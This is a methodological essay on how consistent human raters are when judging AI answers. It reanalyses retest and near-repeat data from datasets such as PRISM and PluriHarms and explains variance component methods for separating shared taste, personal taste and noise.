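Agreement this close to perfect is suspicious, because raters in other datasets agree 60–80% of the time. It is partly due to the test requiring the other raters to be unanimous, but the filtering by Wang and colleagues probably matters more. Suppose the limit from HelpSteer2 applied here, so that the three scores kept for a pair could be at most two points apart, and two raters scored a pair 2. A third rater who preferred the other answer would have scored it −1 or lower, at least three points away, so the pair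 would not be in the data.

The same is true whenever the other two scores average more than 1.5, because at least one of them must then be 2 or 3. That limit alone would guarantee the two figures of 100%. Disagreement could remain only where two raters gave a 1 and the third gave a −1. Strong preferences may still be more widely shared, but measuring how much more would require unfiltered judgments.

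Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% does not imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3. They add that a strong mark could reflect either a large difference in merit or a small amount of noise, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

### Raters who repeat judgments of the same AI output

Estimating how much of the disagreement about AI answers is lasting requires several people to judge the same output and then judge it again. Apart from the repeated items in the PRISM dataset, few studies have collected such judgments. The closest to a preference study is *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which 14 participants chose between pairs of machine translations, and 100 of the 400 pairs appeared twice. The researchers picked translations of similar length but with different automatic quality scores.

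Krippendorff's alpha was 0.239 between raters and 0.509 between a rater's own two choices. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If chance would produce the same disagreement in both comparisons, the lasting share is

1 − (1 − 0.509) / (1 − 0.239) = 0.35

About a third of the disagreement was therefore stable. Because a translation can be wrong, some of it may come from stable differences in how well the raters knew the languages.

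A follow-up, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), describes two ways to improve agreement. Dropping raters who contradicted themselves helped for scores on a five-point scale. Dropping translations whose ratings varied widely helped most for pairwise choices, bringing alpha to 0.39. This may mean that disagreement on pairwise choices came more from the pairs than from particular raters, although dropping disputed items raises agreement whatever caused the disputes.

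In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts grade a chemistry assistant's answers to 30 questions. The experts used a three-point scale for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the assistant had stayed within its intended role. Five of the questions appeared twice, and experts gave the same grade both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average kappa between two experts was 0.59. The same calculation gives a lasting share of about 24%, but this is very rough because the first kappa comes from five questions and the second from 30.

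Some of these lasting differences came from how the experts read the instructions. One expert judged that the assistant had done less than its role required in 1 of 30 answers, while another judged so in 13, which Granqvist and colleagues attribute to different interpretations of the grading guide. The experts also had notes on what each answer should contain, which left less room for taste than simply asking which answer they preferred.

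*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what is needed, although it concerns what a household or service robot should do. Ten participants looked at 1,800 scenes, such as a wheelchair user in a crowded tourist attraction, and selected the actions they preferred from five reasonable ones. All ten judged the same 20 scenes twice, and the repeats were not marked. The researchers scored each participant by the share of their roughly 100 repeated yes-or-no decisions that stayed the same, then used these scores to give steadier participants more weight in the overall results.

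The weights protect only weakly against carelessness. Participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average. Someone who selected actions at random at that rate would still repeat about half of their decisions, and so would count about half as much as a perfectly consistent participant.

The paper treats the large variation between participants as confirmation that preferences are highly individual, but careless participants would also differ from each other. The 20 repeated scenes could show how much of the variation is stable, but only if the researchers measured agreement between people and each person's self-consistency in the same way. Their score for comparing people is based on the overlap between the actions each selected and gives no credit for actions that both left out, whereas the self-consistency score does. Even with matching measures, the stable share would probably be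 higher than in an ordinary group, because the researchers chose these ten participants from 20 recruits for having the most different questionnaire answers.

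## Repeated ratings in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets

Some raters have scored nearly the same item twice in datasets that were not designed as retests. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such pairs in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In the final version of their paper, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026), they argue that many ratings may not express a preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot on people's judgments.) If they are right, neither averaging those ratings nor personalising to them would help.

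### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The idea of a non-attitude comes from political surveys. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On many policy issues, a person's answer in one interview was a poor predictor of their answer in the next. Converse concluded that many people have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that political elites have fought over for years.

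Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to the questions instead. Achen estimated how much error vague questions and answer categories introduce, and found that this error explained nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because fixed opinions with frequent errors can produce the same data as a mixture of consistent people and people who answer at random. The same problem arises when raters judge a pair twice.

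With only two interviews, a researcher can't tell random fluctuation from a real change of mind. A third interview helps because, if people's views drift, their first and third answers should be less alike than their first and second. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that surveys with three or five rounds suggest almost all the instability is random. This doesn't show whether the randomness comes from the person or the question. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, a recent Harvard study tested both explanations and found both inadequate. It found that 23% of answers change, almost the same share as in a 1948 study of voters. Abercrombie and colleagues' raters reversed a similar share of their labels, about a quarter.

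*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes how people often form a preference while answering, and how equivalent ways of asking can produce different preferences. For example, someone may choose A over B but give B the higher number when scoring each separately. Unlike a non-attitude, such a preference could look stable if the researcher always asked in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose repeating an item unchanged to detect non-attitudes and rewording it to detect constructed preferences.

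### Near-identical items in the two datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and collected 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote whatever they liked, and up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated these answers side by side on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to each later message for the participant to rate.

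In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). A language model had written 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The final 150 include at most two versions of any one request.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar texts that the same person had scored. They measured similarity with a program that converts texts to lists of numbers, where a similarity of 1 means a perfect match, and required at least 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

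The 15-point threshold makes these rates hard to interpret. The researchers chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. If shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, however large that standard deviation is. Rates of 20% and 36% therefore don't show that raters are unusually erratic.

The PluriHarms rate also counts differences that the researchers expected. The 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven. Of the 219 pairs of scores more than 15 points apart, 106 differed in the direction the researchers expected. So nearly half of the apparent inconsistencies may have occurred because raters noticed that one prompt was more harmful.

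### Why the typical PRISM rater looks so inconsistent

The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, nearly three times the overall rate of 19.9%. In PluriHarms, the median rater's rate (36.7%) is almost the same as the overall rate (35.7%). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from the medians that inconsistency is routine for typical raters and not confined to a few unreliable people.

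The two PRISM figures come from different sets of pairs. An earlier draft reported that about 27% of the raters in the 683-pair set had at least one inconsistent pair. The rest had none, so the median rater in that set had an inconsistency rate of zero. The 56.4% figure comes from a much larger set in an appendix.

| Set of pairs | Pairs | At least 15 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, smaller set | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
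| PRISM, larger set | 43,933 | 24,138 (54.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

The 43,933 pairs seem to be pairs of answers to the same opening message, shown together on one screen, though the appendix doesn't define them exactly. They come from about 1,400 people, or roughly 31 pairs each. These people held fewer than six conversations each, on subjects of their own choosing, so they can't have written that many near-identical messages. But each opening message produced up to four answers, which make up to six pairs. PRISM contains about 30,000 answers to opening messages, enough for at least 42,000 same-screen pairs, which is close to 43,933.

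Most of the larger set therefore seems to consist of different models' answers to the same message, scored side by side. That would also explain why the rate barely changes (54.0% to 55.0%) when the similarity threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.95. If most pairs do share a message, a gap of 15 points usually means that the participant liked one answer better than another, as the form invited them to say, and the 56.4% is not evidence that typical raters contradict themselves. The smaller set is better evidence, and most raters in it showed no inconsistency, although they averaged fewer than two pairs each.

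### Forty-four exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to those with the same message, answer and model. This left 44 pairs, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. For example, one participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. They attributed four to measurement problems, such as a participant giving scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the question. They considered only one case, a pair of scores for an AI's agreement with a political statement, to be a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

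| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Measurement problem | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 57% is a share of inconsistent repeats only, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in general. The paper does not report how many exact repeats had scores less than 15 points apart. If exact repeats were inconsistent as often as the 683 pairs, the 25 non-attitudes would be about 11% of all exact repeats (0.199 × 0.57). The true share could be higher, since someone who moved the slider at random would still land within 15 points of their first score about 28% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they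 can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

The classification depends heavily on what the message was about. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, and decided that nobody could for greetings. They take the strong link between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but their own rules would produce that link even if raters behaved identically on every kind of content. One participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to a reply to a thank-you message, which the researchers called a non-attitude. They called scores of 100 and 50 for a reply to a short-story request a constructed preference. The two categories can't be told apart from these scores, and neither case tests sensitivity to framing because the wording didn't change between ratings.

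Some of the 44 pairs are also probably not repeats over time. Several of the examples are replies to mid-conversation remarks, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." To see the same reply on two occasions, the participant would have had to type the same sentence in two conversations with the same model and get the same answer word for word. A simpler explanation is that the model gave the same answer twice in a single turn, and the participant saw both copies side by side. Giving identical texts different scores on one screen still suggests careless scoring, but it doesn't test whether a preference lasts.

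The slider's starting position could explain some of these gaps. Kirk and colleagues found a spike at exactly 50, the score recorded when a participant doesn't move the slider. Someone who dragged one slider to 100 and left the matching one untouched would appear to have changed their mind by 50 points. A score of 50 appears in four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, including the "Hello" exchange.

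Even when the repeated ratings came from separate conversations, the scores may have depended on the other answers on the screen. A participant might give a plain greeting 100 beside a garbled reply and 10 beside three friendlier ones, without changing how they rank greetings. A participant whose scores vary this way could still have preferences that persist across conversations.

### Reworded prompts

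PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used its seven similar pairs to test whether wording affects the scores. One researcher judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words.

| Request | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
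| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points, and one person scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. In the other four pairs, people scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher than the other in 7.9% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

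Showing a framing effect requires evidence that scores change more when the wording changes than when it stays the same. PluriHarms can't provide that evidence because it has no exact repeats. For the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points, but the average hardly changed because some scores rose and others fell. Occasion noise alone would produce that pattern.

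The reactor prompts are better evidence that wording affects ratings, because the average fell by 15 points and random slips should mostly have cancelled out. But one prompt is about ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power output, which some raters may have taken for an engineer's legitimate aim. Those raters would have been responding to a difference in meaning.

Each rater's two scores for the Goldman Sachs prompts may agree partly because most raters scored both near zero, which left little room for a difference. The same applies at the high end of the scale, where the prompts about gaining children's trust online averaged 85.9 and 79.5. Only 3% of raters scored those prompts more than 15 points apart in the unexpected direction, the lowest rate of the four unequal pairs.

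Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, using two reworded pairs from PluriHarms. The average score shifted significantly for one pair, and about 13% of participants (two people) changed a score by at least 15 points. These results are hard to reconcile because the reported averages imply a shift of about 26 points or more on one pair, which two people out of 15 could hardly have produced alone.

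### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Would removing inconsistent raters change the majority's verdict? To find out, the researchers needed an inconsistency score for every PluriHarms rater. They used three language models to assign the prompts to themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and then calculated, for each rater and theme,

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of their scores in random sets of prompts of the same size

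They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. The half of raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65.

The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

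The main text says that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority labels, but it flipped only 17 of 150, or 11.3%. Removing inconsistent raters and, in a separate test, removing consistent ones flipped 28 labels in total, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine the two tests. The 11.3% also needs a baseline, because some prompts are close to an even split and dividing the raters into two random halves would flip some of their labels too.

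A more serious problem with the ratio itself is that it may largely reflect which prompts a theme contains. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to vary in harm, so a careful rater should give very different scores within a theme. In the researchers' model of the ratio, only 11% of the unexplained variance lay between raters, while 51% lay between themes, which is consistent with this explanation.

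The limits of the scale can also make strict raters look more consistent than lenient ones. For example, nine prompts might have severities of 10, 20 and so on up to 90, with the worst five forming a theme. A strict rater adds 40 points to every severity, up to the maximum of 100, and a lenient rater subtracts 40, down to the minimum of 0. Both would give the same scores if asked again.

| | Scores within the theme | Inconsistency ratio |
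|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.05 |
| Lenient rater | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0.67 |

Something similar may have happened in PluriHarms, because harmless prompts are less likely to belong to a harm theme but can still appear in the random sets. Filtering by the ratio would then remove lenient raters even if their ratings were perfectly consistent. The average harm score would rise and some labels would flip because the filter had excluded people with a different view of harm.

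Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so a developer could not use those traits to screen raters in advance.

### Alternative explanations

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that richer noise models exist, such as ones that estimate how reliable each rater is, but argue that these are not enough because the types of response need different remedies. A non-attitude carries no information about values, but a constructed preference may carry some if the wording stays fixed. They add that the errors are not symmetric, since inconsistent raters judge harm more leniently. The argument about remedies is sound in principle, but developers can act on it only if they can tell the types apart, and the researchers concede that an extreme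 non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look the same. The argument about leniency is weak because it rests on the inconsistency ratio.

Systematic errors do not average out, even over many judgments. The reactor prompts support this if they really are equivalent, because recruiting more raters would not remove a 15-point shift that affects the whole group. Averaging worked well for the other two equivalent pairs, where the group's scores differed by about one point or less.

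Inattention may explain the inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues counter that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and that these inconsistencies vary with content and wording. But someone can pass a check and lose concentration later. PluriHarms raters answered about 60 survey questions before scoring 150 prompts, and the median session took 65 minutes. Inattention also explains untouched sliders in PRISM better than a lack of opinion does.

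PluriHarms contains evidence that raters were not mostly answering at random. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it was given the group's average scores instead. A person's own scores would not have helped if they were unrelated to that person. However, the improvement could come from general strictness as much as from particular views about harm, and the data cover only a single session.

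Another objection is that repeated ratings take up time that raters could spend on new items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend showing at least 20 other items before repeating one, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That many repeats is cheap and enough to estimate consistency for the dataset as a whole, but less useful for judging individual raters. For a rater who reverses a quarter of their choices, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

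Ghafouri and colleagues concede that no consistency check can detect raters who interpret a criterion differently. They suggest looking for such differences by interviewing raters about how they understood the question, or by checking whether particular items work differently for different groups.

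## Splitting ratings into shared taste, personal taste and noise

When people score answers on a scale instead of choosing between them, researchers can use variance component analysis to estimate how much of the variation comes from shared taste, personal taste and noise. It goes further than the intraclass correlation because it can separate personal taste from noise, provided that raters score the same items more than once. In Broukhim and colleagues' study of chatbot answers, which left the two unseparated, about three quarters of the variance in a single rating could have been either lasting taste or passing error.

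### The parts of a rating

The method treats each score as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item + rater + rater-by-item interaction + error

Suppose scores on a 100-point slider average 60, and most people rate a particular answer 8 points higher. A strict rater scores everything 5 points lower than others do. But this rater enjoys the answer's dry tone, which adds 10 points, and is in a hurry today, which takes off 3. The score is 60 + 8 − 5 + 10 − 3 = 70. A researcher can't recover these parts from one score, but with many raters and items can estimate how much each part varies.

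Say the variances are 30 for items, 10 for raters, 25 for the interaction and 35 for error. If two raters score the same items, their scores have only the item part in common. A rater's leniency adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on the correlation, which is

30 / (30 + 25 + 35) = 0.33

If one rater scores the items twice, the two sets of scores also share that rater's particular likings, and the correlation is

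(30 + 25) / (30 + 25 + 35) = 0.61

If each rater scores each item only once, the researcher can still estimate the 30 and the 10, but can estimate the interaction and the error only as a sum, 60. The same data could come from raters who all have the same taste and make large errors (interaction 0, error 60), or from raters who have strong personal tastes and make no errors (interaction 60, error 0). A rater's correlation with themselves would be 0.33 in the first population and 1.00 in the second. The same problem arises in more elaborate designs. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, where online workers scored how creative people's ideas were, about 14% of the variance was a mix of error and the three-way interaction of person, task and rater.

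Having raters score the same items twice solves the problem, because only error differs between a rater's two scores for an item. Half the average squared difference between those scores estimates the error variance, here 35. Subtracting that from the combined variance of 60 leaves 25 for the interaction. So, leaving aside differences in leniency, 25/60, or 42%, of the disagreement between raters is lasting. For binary choices, the corresponding step is to subtract raters' disagreement with themselves from their disagreement with each other.

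### Choosing between more raters and more repeats

Variance component analysis is the core of generalizability theory, a framework for estimating how much a score would change with different raters, items or occasions. Each source of variation is a "facet", and what the researcher wants to measure is the "object of measurement". For example, in *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others*, the facets were the rater (the older adult or a proxy) and the occasion, of which there were three.

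A researcher first estimates the variances for a single rating, then uses them to predict how dependable other designs would be. If n raters each score every item k times, the reliability of the average as a measure of general appeal is

30 / (30 + 25/n + 35/(n × k))

When measuring general appeal, adding new raters improves reliability more than having the same raters score again. Ten raters scoring once give a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for five raters scoring twice, which takes the same number of ratings.

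The advice changes if the researcher wants to measure one person's own liking for each item. The interaction is then part of that measurement, and if the person scores each item k times, the reliability is 55 / (55 + 35/k). It rises from 0.61 with one score per item to 0.76 with two and 0.86 with four, but adding more raters does not improve it.

### An index of personal taste

*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) used repeated ratings to measure how far people share a taste in faces. Highly reliable average ratings don't show that taste is largely shared, though psychologists had often drawn that conclusion from ratings of attractiveness. Hönekopp pointed out that 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 still produce an average with a reliability of 0.90. Low agreement between two judges doesn't prove that taste is personal either. If different judges' ratings correlate at 0.40, and each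 judge's first and second ratings also correlate at 0.40, everything stable in the ratings is shared.

Hönekopp's index is the personal share of the stable variance:

interaction / (interaction + item)

In the running example it is 25/55 = 0.45. Calculating it from the two correlations also gives about 0.45: (0.61 − 0.33) / 0.61. Under this model, a correlation between two ratings of the same items is already a share of variance, so it is a mistake to square both correlations first, as some researchers do. Squaring them here would raise the result to 0.70.

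A second version of the index counts leniency as personal taste, which gives (25 + 10) / (25 + 10 + 30) = 0.54. A strict judge may like the faces less or may just use the scale differently. Hönekopp gives the example of two people who both prefer Paul to Peter, though only one of them would go on a date with Paul. In the largest of three experiments, judges who gave higher scores also tended to look at the faces for longer (correlations of 0.23 to 0.31), which Hönekopp takes as a sign that leniency partly reflects real liking. The correlations are small, though, and slow, careful people might also use the scale differently. The issue largely disappears when raters choose between two AI answers.

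In each experiment, judges rated photographs on a seven-point scale and rated them again a week later in a new order. The last column below is calculated from Hönekopp's variances and leaves out leniency.

| Experiment | Item | Interaction | Rater | Error | Index | Index with leniency | Share of disagreement that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 77 white faces | 34% | 33% | 13% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.57 | 64% |
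| 2: 60 faces, mixed | 26% | 33% | 15% | 22% | 0.56 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 3: 54 white faces | 33% | 26% | 19% | 19% | 0.44 | 0.57 | 57% |

Personal and shared taste were about equally strong. For the second experiment, Hönekopp recruited Asian, Black and white judges and showed them faces from all three groups. He expected this to maximize the influence of personal taste, but the index rose only moderately.

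The lasting share shows how much of a disagreement is stable and how much is noise. The index can't show this because it compares personal taste with shared taste and ignores error. The lasting share is around 60% for faces, far higher than the fifth to a third found for labelled texts. Williams and Garrido (2025) describe typical correlations for social judgments of faces as 0.3 to 0.4 between people and about 0.7 within one person, which would put the lasting share at 50–57%.

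The index also depends heavily on which items a researcher picks. When Hönekopp kept only the middle half of the faces by average attractiveness, the index rose to 0.84. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 0.35. The interaction variance hardly differed between the two sets (0.64 and 0.68), but the item variance rose from 0.13 to 1.26. So if a developer finds that personal taste dominates ratings of two similar chatbots, this may only mean that the chatbots' answers were about equally good.

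### Faces, objects and patterns

A team at Princeton University tested the method on images for which they already had a good idea of the right answer. They asked 124 online participants to rate beauty on a seven-point scale. Each person saw 50 faces, 50 computer-generated objects or 50 grids of randomly coloured squares, and rated every image twice in one session. The researchers expected people to agree about the faces, to have steady but conflicting tastes in the objects, and to have no steady taste in the grids.

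| Items | Correlation between raters | Correlation with oneself | Share of disagreement that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.34 | 0.62 | 42% |
| Objects | 0.00 | 0.49 | 49% |
| Patterns | 0.00 | 0.07 | 7% |

The correlations and variance components both matched these expectations. Item variance was sizeable for faces and close to zero for the other two, and the interaction variance was large for objects. The last column, calculated from the correlations, shows that agreement between raters is a poor guide to whether their disagreements last. People agreed moderately about faces and not at all about objects, yet nearly half of the disagreement was stable for both.

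The pattern ratings also show a weakness in counting leniency as taste. Their only substantial stable component was the difference between raters' average ratings. One person can rate every pattern about a 2 and another about a 5, in both rounds, without either preferring any pattern to another. The second version of Hönekopp's index would count this difference as personal taste.

How much people agree about a set of objects also depends on what they are judging. The researchers had chosen these objects because people disagreed about their beauty, but people agreed very strongly about how dangerous the same objects looked.

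To find out how much data the method needs, the team simulated 356,400 datasets with 20 to 100 raters, 10 to 60 items and two ratings of each item. Estimates were reasonably precise with at least 60 raters and 30 items. Extra raters could not easily make up for a shortage of items. Estimates of raters' consistency were no better with 100 raters and ten items than with 20 raters and 20 items. Estimates of the interaction, which matters most for personal taste, improved more with extra raters once there were more than ten items.

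Two ratings per item were too few for a stable estimate. In earlier data, students had rated 66 faces or 66 objects ten times each. Shared taste made up between 39% and 62% of the stable variance in the face ratings, depending on which two of the ten rounds the researchers used, so the choice of rounds could reverse the conclusion about whether shared or personal taste was stronger. Estimates settled after about six rounds. Only 19 students rated the faces, so a larger group might need fewer rounds, but the researchers recommend more than two in any case.

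Sixty raters scoring 30 items three times would produce 5,400 ratings. That is fewer than in most preference datasets, but no retest in AI research has combined that many raters, items and repeats. Abercrombie and colleagues had 200 texts but only 16 raters and two rounds. Boerstler and colleagues had 52 participants and up to 20 repeats, but of only six kidney cases. The simulations assumed scores on a nine-point scale. A binary choice carries less information, so a study of pairwise comparisons would probably need more data.

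### How the question changes the balance

In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024) looked for conditions that shift the balance between shared and personal taste. According to the 2023 version of the paper, shared variance was larger for simple judgments made directly from a face, such as masculinity, while personal variance was larger for complex ones such as trustworthiness. More diverse faces increased shared variance, in line with Hönekopp's reanalysis.

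Other research has found similar results. The review *Face evaluation* attributes most of the meaningful variance in judgments of traits like trustworthiness to differences between observers. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (2024), with 993 participants, found that personal taste also contributed substantially to first impressions of voices. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied Hönekopp's method to abstract art and found a much larger personal share than for faces.

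If the pattern carries over to AI answers, raters should agree more on whether an answer is in French than on whether it is helpful. A single figure for personal taste in "preference data" would then mean little unless we knew which question the raters answered.

The 2023 version also reports that yes-or-no responses produced more shared variance than scales with many points. Someone who finds a face slightly more trustworthy than others do may still answer "yes" like everyone else, whereas a scale would record the difference. Pairwise choices might hide mild personal tastes in the same way, though the study didn't test them.

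### How much one person's ratings vary

All of these estimates depend on measuring error correctly, and repeated ratings can understate it if people remember their earlier answers. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) measured this effect. Fifty people rated the beauty of 75 varied photographs on a slider from 1 to 7 and later rated them again. The difference between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91. Because both ratings contribute error to that difference, the standard deviation of the error in a single rating was 0.91/√2 = 0.64. Hönekopp's judges, who rated a different set of pictures twice, a week apart, had errors of 0.62 to 0.67.

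To isolate memory, the researchers gave each photograph a short first name, such as Liv or Fred. In another round, participants saw only the name and rated the picture from memory. These ratings were far from the originals, with a standard deviation of 2.23 after a correction for lucky guesses about which name went with which picture. Pombo and colleagues then treated an ordinary repeat rating as a blend of memory and fresh perception, in which each counts in proportion to its reliability (one divided by its variance). Taking memory out gives

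1/0.91² − 1/2.23² ≈ 1/1.00²

Without memory, the standard deviation would have been 1.00 instead of 0.91. Pombo and colleagues consider a 10% error negligible, which is fair for describing how much ratings vary, but it matters more for measuring personal taste. Correcting for memory raises the error variance by about a fifth, and all of that increase must be subtracted from the interaction. In the running example, error would go from 35 to 42 and the interaction from 25 to 18, so the lasting share of disagreement would drop from 42% to about 30%.

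Memory lowered the standard deviation more when people had fewer pictures to rate. The standard deviation was 0.24 before correction and 0.52 after it with a single photograph, compared with 0.64 and 0.73 with nine. Even the corrected figures rise with the number of pictures, perhaps because people spread their attention more thinly or because more time passed between ratings. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

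Repeating the order of items in a retest can also make people look more consistent than they are. This made no detectable difference for varied photographs. But for 75 photographs of one model in one outfit, each rating tended to drift towards the one before it, and the variance of the differences between rounds was about 11% lower when the order stayed the same. Answers to a single prompt can be very alike, so keeping them in the same order in a retest might make some of this drift look like lasting taste.

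### When a lasting difference counts as noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein made a similar division of judgments popular in their 2021 book, *Noise*, but they use the word more broadly. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, explains the terms. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, such as one oncologist always marking out a larger area for treatment. Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases. Part of it is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue. The two main kinds add up as squares:

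system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In the running example, this is 70 = 10 + 60. The pattern noise of 60 consists of 25 for the interaction, which is stable, and 35 for error, which corresponds to occasion noise.

The book counts the 25 as noise, while Hönekopp counts it as taste, because they are considering different kinds of judgment. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that noise means "unwanted" variability, and that variability is sometimes desirable. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong, however firmly each would repeat the diagnosis next week. Asking the same doctor again would reduce only the 35. Removing the 25 takes a second doctor or better training. If two people disagree about a poem, neither has to be wrong, and a developer would need to learn the 25 to personalise.

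The term fits well where a benchmark has right answers. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found appreciable level and pattern noise in the labels of two such benchmarks, enough to change the estimated performance of people and ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant margin. The term fits grant reviews less clearly, because a funder has to make a single decision about each application but may not want reviewers who all think alike. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, based on 134,000 reviews, attributes most of the disagreement to pattern and occasion noise rather than differences in leniency. It also treats some disagreement as useful, because reviewers bring different expertise.

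Ratings of AI answers often mix judgments of taste with judgments of fact. One rater may mark down a medical answer for its cold tone, and another because of a mistaken belief about the drug it recommends. Both would give the same rating next month, so both add to the interaction. The variances can show that a difference lasts, but deciding whether the question had a correct answer requires other evidence.

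### Stable tendencies across different items

Repeating identical items requires extra ratings, so some researchers instead look for tendencies that a person shows across different items. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compares how people and language models understand emotions. Participants imagined everyday situations, such as ones that made them feel guilt or pride, and answered 17 questions about each on an 11-point scale, including how pleasant it was and how responsible they felt. The analysis kept 41 people, with an average of 3.7 ratings per situation. Agreement was modest. The average of those ratings had a reliability of 0.44, which implies about 0.18 for one person's rating.

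The researchers then tested whether the disagreement had any structure. For each participant, they calculated how far each answer departed from the average of the others who had rated the same situation. They split the participant's situations at random into two halves and averaged the departures within each half. The two resulting profiles correlated at 0.659, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the participants' identities. Removing each person's general tendency to score high or low left the correlation unchanged, so that tendency can't explain the correlation. The researchers conclude that the variation between raters is "largely structured rather than noise".

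That goes further than the correlation allows. The figures imply that each person rated about 24 situations, so each half averages around 12, and averaging removes most of the noise before the comparison begins. Working backwards with the Spearman-Brown formula gives

0.659 / (12 − 11 × 0.659) = 0.14

Very roughly, a seventh of the variation in how a person's rating of a single situation differed from the consensus reflected a tendency that carried over to other situations. The rest could be error or a stable reaction to that particular situation. The study can't separate these because nobody rated the same situation twice.

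Some of the repeatable part may not reflect differences in how people feel, either. A high score meant dwelling on the cause of the emotion on one question about attention, but shutting it out on another. A participant who misread a scale's direction would differ from the others in the same way in both halves. Both halves also came from the same session, so a passing mood could look like a lasting trait.

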